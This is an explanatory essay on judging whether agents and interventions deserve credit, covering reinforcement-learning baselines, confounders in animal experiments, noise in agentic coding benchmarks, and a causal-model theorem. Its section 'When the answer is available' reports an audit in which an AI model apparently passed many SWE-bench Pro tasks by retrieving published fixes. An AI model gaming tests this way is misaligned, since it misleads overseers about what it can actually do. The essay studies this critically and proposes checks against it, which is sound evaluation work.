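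Some learning methods are called "model-free" because they never predict what an action will lead to. Demski argues that they still contain assumptions that function as a model. Many of these methods divide experience into episodes, such as separate games of chess, and assume that the rewards in each game depend only on the moves in that game. Others learn to estimate how much reward is still to come, and credit an action if the estimate goes up after it.

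The policy gradient method is a harder case for this argument. In its simplest form, it makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before a reward, in proportion to the size of the reward. Demski compares this to giving a chief executive a fraction of a $100,000 profit without knowing whether $100,000 is good or bad. Some of the credit goes to poor decisions, but these errors should cancel out in the long run.

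Suppose the two-grip robot chooses between two equally good grips by coin flip and, after each success, shifts its preference by one unit towards the grip it used. The shifts average zero, as they should, but their variance is 0.60. If the robot instead subtracts its average success rate of 0.6 from each reward, it shifts by 0.4 towards the grip after a success and 0.6 away from it after a failure. The average is still zero, but the variance drops to 0.24, so the robot needs only two fifths as many lifts for the same precision. If it could use separate averages for the morning and the afternoon, the variance would be 0.20.

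An agent can assign credit without a baseline, but it learns more slowly. Demski thinks policy gradient still depends on the agent facing the same situations repeatedly, though he is unsure exactly which assumptions it needs.

A poorly chosen baseline can also mislead an agent. Demski describes a learning system by Jürgen Schmidhuber that sometimes changes its strategy, then undoes the change if its recent rewards are lower than its lifetime average. Such a system can't learn if rewards keep falling for reasons unrelated to its actions. The robot would have this problem if it used grip A on dry boxes all morning and switched to the improved grip B at noon, when the boxes became damp. B lifts 90% of dry boxes and 50% of damp ones, so the robot's success rate would drop from 80% to 50%. It would then go back to A, which lifts only 40% of damp boxes.

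Choosing the grip by coin flip would give the right answer here without a model of damp or of the hour. But the robot still has to assume that each result comes from the grip it just used. If grip A sometimes bent the gripper and made the next few lifts fail, the robot would attribute some of the failures A caused to B. Demski's claim therefore holds for the link between actions and results, but an agent doesn't need a model of everything else that affects them.

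### Pain tests in mice

Researchers who study animal behaviour often assume that laboratory conditions are controlled and have little effect on the results. Chesler, Wilson and colleagues (2002), in *Identification and ranking of genetic and laboratory environment factors*, tested this assumption with 8,034 measurements of heat sensitivity in mice, which one laboratory had made over several years. The mice came from many genetic strains, and one might expect strain to matter most.

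The researchers used a machine-learning algorithm to rank the factors associated with differences in sensitivity. The person who performed the test ranked above the mouse's genes. Season, humidity, the number of mice in a cage, the time of day and the order in which the experimenter took mice from the cage also mattered.

In *Influences of laboratory environment on behavior* (2002), Chesler and colleagues could not determine what distinguished one experimenter from another. Age, sex and experience did not explain the differences, and everyone had learned the procedure from the head of the laboratory or from a student he had trained. The researchers suspected that some people's handling stressed the animals more.

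The rankings came from old records, in which nobody had assigned experimenters to mice at random, so a person who worked only in winter could have received credit for an effect of the season. However, the researchers also ran new experiments, in which genes accounted for 27% of the variation, the environment for 42%, and combinations of the two for another 18%.

The 42% matters most for comparisons within a laboratory. If one person tests all the mice of one strain and a colleague tests all those of another, the experimenter is a confounder, and an apparent difference between the strains could be due to the experimenters. Assigning mice to experimenters at random would prevent this, but it would not remove the 18%, which means that the difference between strains depends on the conditions. Two laboratories could therefore each measure that difference correctly and get different results.

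*Laboratory environmental factors and pain behavior* (Mogil, 2017) uses Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" for influences that researchers don't know about. Stress in the laboratory can make an animal more or less sensitive to pain, so a researcher who doesn't know about the stress can't even predict the direction of the error.

### Stroke drugs that worked by day

Many treatments have protected the brains of rats and mice after a stroke but failed in clinical trials. Esposito, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Potential Circadian Effects on Translational Failure for Neuroprotection*, suggest that the time of day may be part of the reason. Rats and mice are active at night, and researchers usually work during the day, so they usually treat resting animals. Clinical trials also mostly treat patients during the day, when people are active.

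Esposito and colleagues tested three stroke treatments in rodents: extra oxygen, a drug that neutralises harmful molecules called free radicals, and a drug that blocks one kind of receptor on nerve cells. All three reduced the amount of brain tissue that died when the strokes happened in the animals' resting phase, but not in their active phase. One likely reason is that active animals had a smaller penumbra, the area around the worst damage where some blood still flows and cells can survive for a time. Treatments aim to save this area, so there was less for them to save.

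The treatments did protect the animals in the daytime experiments, just as grip D is better in the morning. The mistake was to expect the same benefit in patients whose bodies were in the opposite phase of the daily cycle. Rodents differ from stroke patients in many other ways, though, and Esposito and colleagues claim only that the difference in timing may have contributed to the failures.

Published studies often omit the information needed to look for such effects. Scientific American's *Many Mouse Studies Happen at the Wrong Time of Day* describes a review of 200 papers on behavioural tests. More than half did not clearly state the time of testing, and only 20% reported testing at night. A 2026 review, *Temporal Vulnerability of the Blood-Brain Interface in Stroke*, finds that researchers still assess most animal models of stroke during the day.

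### Coding tests for AI systems

AI developers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In an agentic coding benchmark, the system can run programs, install software and try again when something fails. The top systems' scores often differ by a few percentage points, and people tend to treat such a lead as a difference in ability.

Some leads of this size are due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in public software. They tested three models, each with two kinds of supporting software. A system's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Attempts at the same task often diverged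 within the first few percent of the text and then followed different approaches.

Most papers report one run, but if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a researcher would need about nine runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points.

More runs do not help if the systems being compared run on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, didn't match the official ones. Anthropic's computers stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, whereas the official setup allowed temporary excesses. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings for computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

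Crashes explain only part of this. With three times the recommended resources, the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then reduced these failures by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, because the extra memory let the model use approaches that had been impossible before.

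On one task, some models start by installing a large set of data analysis software. If memory is tight, the task crashes before they write any code. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves, which takes much less memory. Which strategy is better can therefore depend on the memory limit, just as the choice between grips A and C depends on damp.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic says the results seem to hold for other companies' models but that it has not tested this rigorously. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the systems ran under the same documented conditions. When each company tests its own model on its own machines, the machines are a confounder in any comparison of the models' scores.

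Anthropic has also observed informally that success rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it. The company has not measured the effect.

### When the answer is available

A system can also pass a coding test by looking up the answer. SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that have already been fixed, and the fixes are often still on the web. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, describes an audit in which one AI model read the records of 731 attempts by another, Claude Opus 4.8, on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

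Cursor then removed the history of later changes from the software and blocked most access to the internet. The scores on SWE-bench Pro changed as follows:

| Model | Usual conditions | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than a point.

The drop for Opus 4.8 is much smaller than one might expect from the 63%. If Opus could not have solved any of the problems whose fixes it retrieved, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73%, so Opus could apparently have solved about three quarters of those problems by itself. Opus therefore retrieved the fix in most of its successes, but only about one success in six depended on doing so. An auditor can learn from the records how each success came about, but needs the restricted run to estimate how often Opus would have succeeded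 without retrieval.

Restricting access to the answers can also change which model scores higher. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by about 3 points under the usual conditions but trailed it by more than 4 under restricted access.

Cursor ran this study and has a commercial interest in the comparison, although its own model had the largest drop. It also says it prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own. The restrictions may also have blocked ordinary help, such as documentation, in which case some of the drop is unrelated to retrieving fixes. Jain notes that the results depend on the instructions given to the models, and that SWE-bench has since removed later changes from its software histories.

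The right score depends on what a customer needs. A new bug has no published fix to find, so the restricted score is probably the better guide to how a model would handle one. But programmers at work have internet access, and a model that uses it well may be more useful than its restricted score suggests.

### Does GPT-4o have good and bad hours?

Tschisgale and Wulff asked GPT-4o their physics question to find out whether its performance varied with the time of day. They suspected that when many people use a language model at once, its provider might save computing power in ways that make the answers worse. They sent the question to the same version of the model ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025.

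Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each group of ten scores and looked for rhythms with a Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different frequencies and measures the strength of each. To judge which waves were real, they shuffled the series 1,000 times and counted a wave as significant if it was stronger than the wave of the same frequency in 95% of the shuffled series. Six waves passed, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff calculated that these waves together explained 20.3% of the variance in the averages. They concluded that GPT-4o's performance follows a daily rhythm that changes over the week.

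Their own figures give reason to doubt this. The calculations that follow are not in their paper. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. If nothing but chance were at work, the variance of an average of ten answers would be

0.260² / 10 = 0.00676.

The paper doesn't state the actual variance of the averages, but one can work it out. The strengths of the six waves add up to 0.001392. If that is 20.3% of the total, the total is

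0.001392 / 0.203 = 0.00686.

So chance alone would produce almost exactly the observed variation. If rhythms had contributed 20% of the variance, the total should have been about 0.0082. With about 700 averages, an estimate of the variance is typically off by about 5%. These data could hide a weak rhythm, but a rhythm of the claimed strength should have made the variance noticeably larger.

Chance could also have produced the six waves. The analysis tested 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. In a series with no rhythm, four or five waves should therefore pass, and six or more would pass over a quarter of the time if the frequencies were independent. Each of the six waves accounts for an average of 3.4% of the variance as the paper calculates it, so four or five waves of the same strength that passed by chance would seem to account for about 15%.

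No 24-hour wave passed the test. Tschisgale and Wulff explain that if a daily rhythm changes over the week, some of its strength moves to periods of 21 and 28 hours. The 21.0-hour wave fits this well, but the 30.9-hour wave does not, a mismatch they attribute to the limited resolution of the analysis. The 24-hour wave would vanish completely only if the daily patterns on different days of the week also cancelled out. If GPT-4o did worse at busy times and the effect was only weaker at weekends, the strongest daily wave would still be at 24 hours.

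The paper also matches the 9.6-hour wave to predicted periods of 10.6 and 9.2 hours. These periods seem to be miscalculated, because the formula gives 12.9 and 11.2 hours.

A stricter test would compare the strongest wave in the real series with the strongest wave of any frequency in each shuffled series. Researchers could also check whether rhythms found in the first half of the data appear in the second half. This evidence does not establish that GPT-4o performs better at some hours than others, though it may, since the suggested mechanism is plausible and the study covered only one question.

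### Success under every change

A strategy that works in many surroundings deserves more trust than one that has worked in only one. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it does well under a large enough range of changes.

In this setting, an agent observes some facts, makes a decision and earns a reward that depends on the decision and the state of the world. A tester can change the world by setting a variable from outside or by replacing each of its values with another, and can apply such changes with any chosen probability. The agent is told which change is in force but cannot practise under it. If the agent makes the best decision under every such change, then for almost all tasks, anyone who knows how the rewards work can use its decisions to reconstruct the causal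 graph, along with the probabilities of all the variables that affect the reward.

A simple version of the argument uses grips A and C. C beats A by 50 points on damp boxes and loses to it by 30 on dry ones, so C is better when more than 37.5% of the boxes are damp. A tester tells the robot that she will soak a certain share of the boxes, chosen at random, and gradually raises that share. The robot switches from A to C when the share reaches one sixth. If *p* is the share of boxes that were damp anyway, then

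1/6 + (5/6) × *p* = 0.375,

so *p* is 25%. The tester has found out from the robot's choices how often boxes are damp, even if the robot has no humidity sensor. Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points like this to work out the arrows between variables as well as their probabilities.

If the agent's decisions are close to optimal but not perfect, the tester can still recover an approximate model. This model may omit weak causal links, and when the agent's losses are small, the model's errors grow in proportion to them. Richens and Everitt tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and found that the reconstructed models became less accurate as the agents' losses increased. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find a good strategy under any of these changes.

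The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The list of variables must include every common cause of the variables on it. The agent doesn't have to observe them all, but it has to cope with changes to each of them.
- The decision must not affect the variables that determine the reward. This excludes a robot that damages its gripper by choosing badly. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases.
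- The agent must do well immediately, without any further learning after the change.

The theorem explains why the fixed-rate robot cannot be reliable everywhere. The robot has no variable for damp, so it can't respond correctly when somebody announces that more boxes will be damp. Other agents don't need a model because their goals are less demanding. A robot that chooses between A and C by coin flip lifts 65% of boxes whatever the weather, but when every box is damp this is 25 percentage points below the best it could do. EXP3 can find the better grip after a change, but only by trying both.

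The theorem is less useful for deciding whether a particular agent deserves credit, because no tester can try every possible change, or deliberately change a variable that nobody has thought of. An agent that passes ten tests might have a causal model, or a strategy that happens to suit those ten situations. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes has learned part of the causal model, but do not prove it. Their result also shows only that a graph could be worked out from the agent's decisions, not that the agent contains anything resembling one.

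### Checks to make before giving credit

These checks start with whether the agent succeeded at all and end with how its strategy would do elsewhere:

1. Read some of the records to see how the successes came about. This supports the claim that the agent succeeded at the intended task and did not, for example, find the answer online.
2. Repeat the whole test several times and report how much the scores vary. This supports the claim that the agent's success was more than a lucky run.
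3. Measure what happens if the agent does nothing, acts at random or keeps its old strategy. The difference shows how much of the success here the new strategy could have caused.
4. Choose at random which strategy to use on each trial, under the same conditions and close together in time. This is the main support for the claim that the strategy caused the success here.
5. Compare the strategy with itself in an A/A test. This also supports the causal claim, by checking the comparison itself.
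6. Confirm any pattern found by searching, such as a daily rhythm, in new data. Until then, it is weak evidence that a hidden factor affected the results.
7. Repeat the comparison at times and places drawn at random from those where the agent will work. This supports the claim that the strategy will succeed elsewhere, as long as conditions there stay the same.
8. Keep the strategy and change the surroundings one condition at a time, including some that seem as irrelevant as the soldering iron did. This supports the claim that the strategy will succeed under those particular changes.
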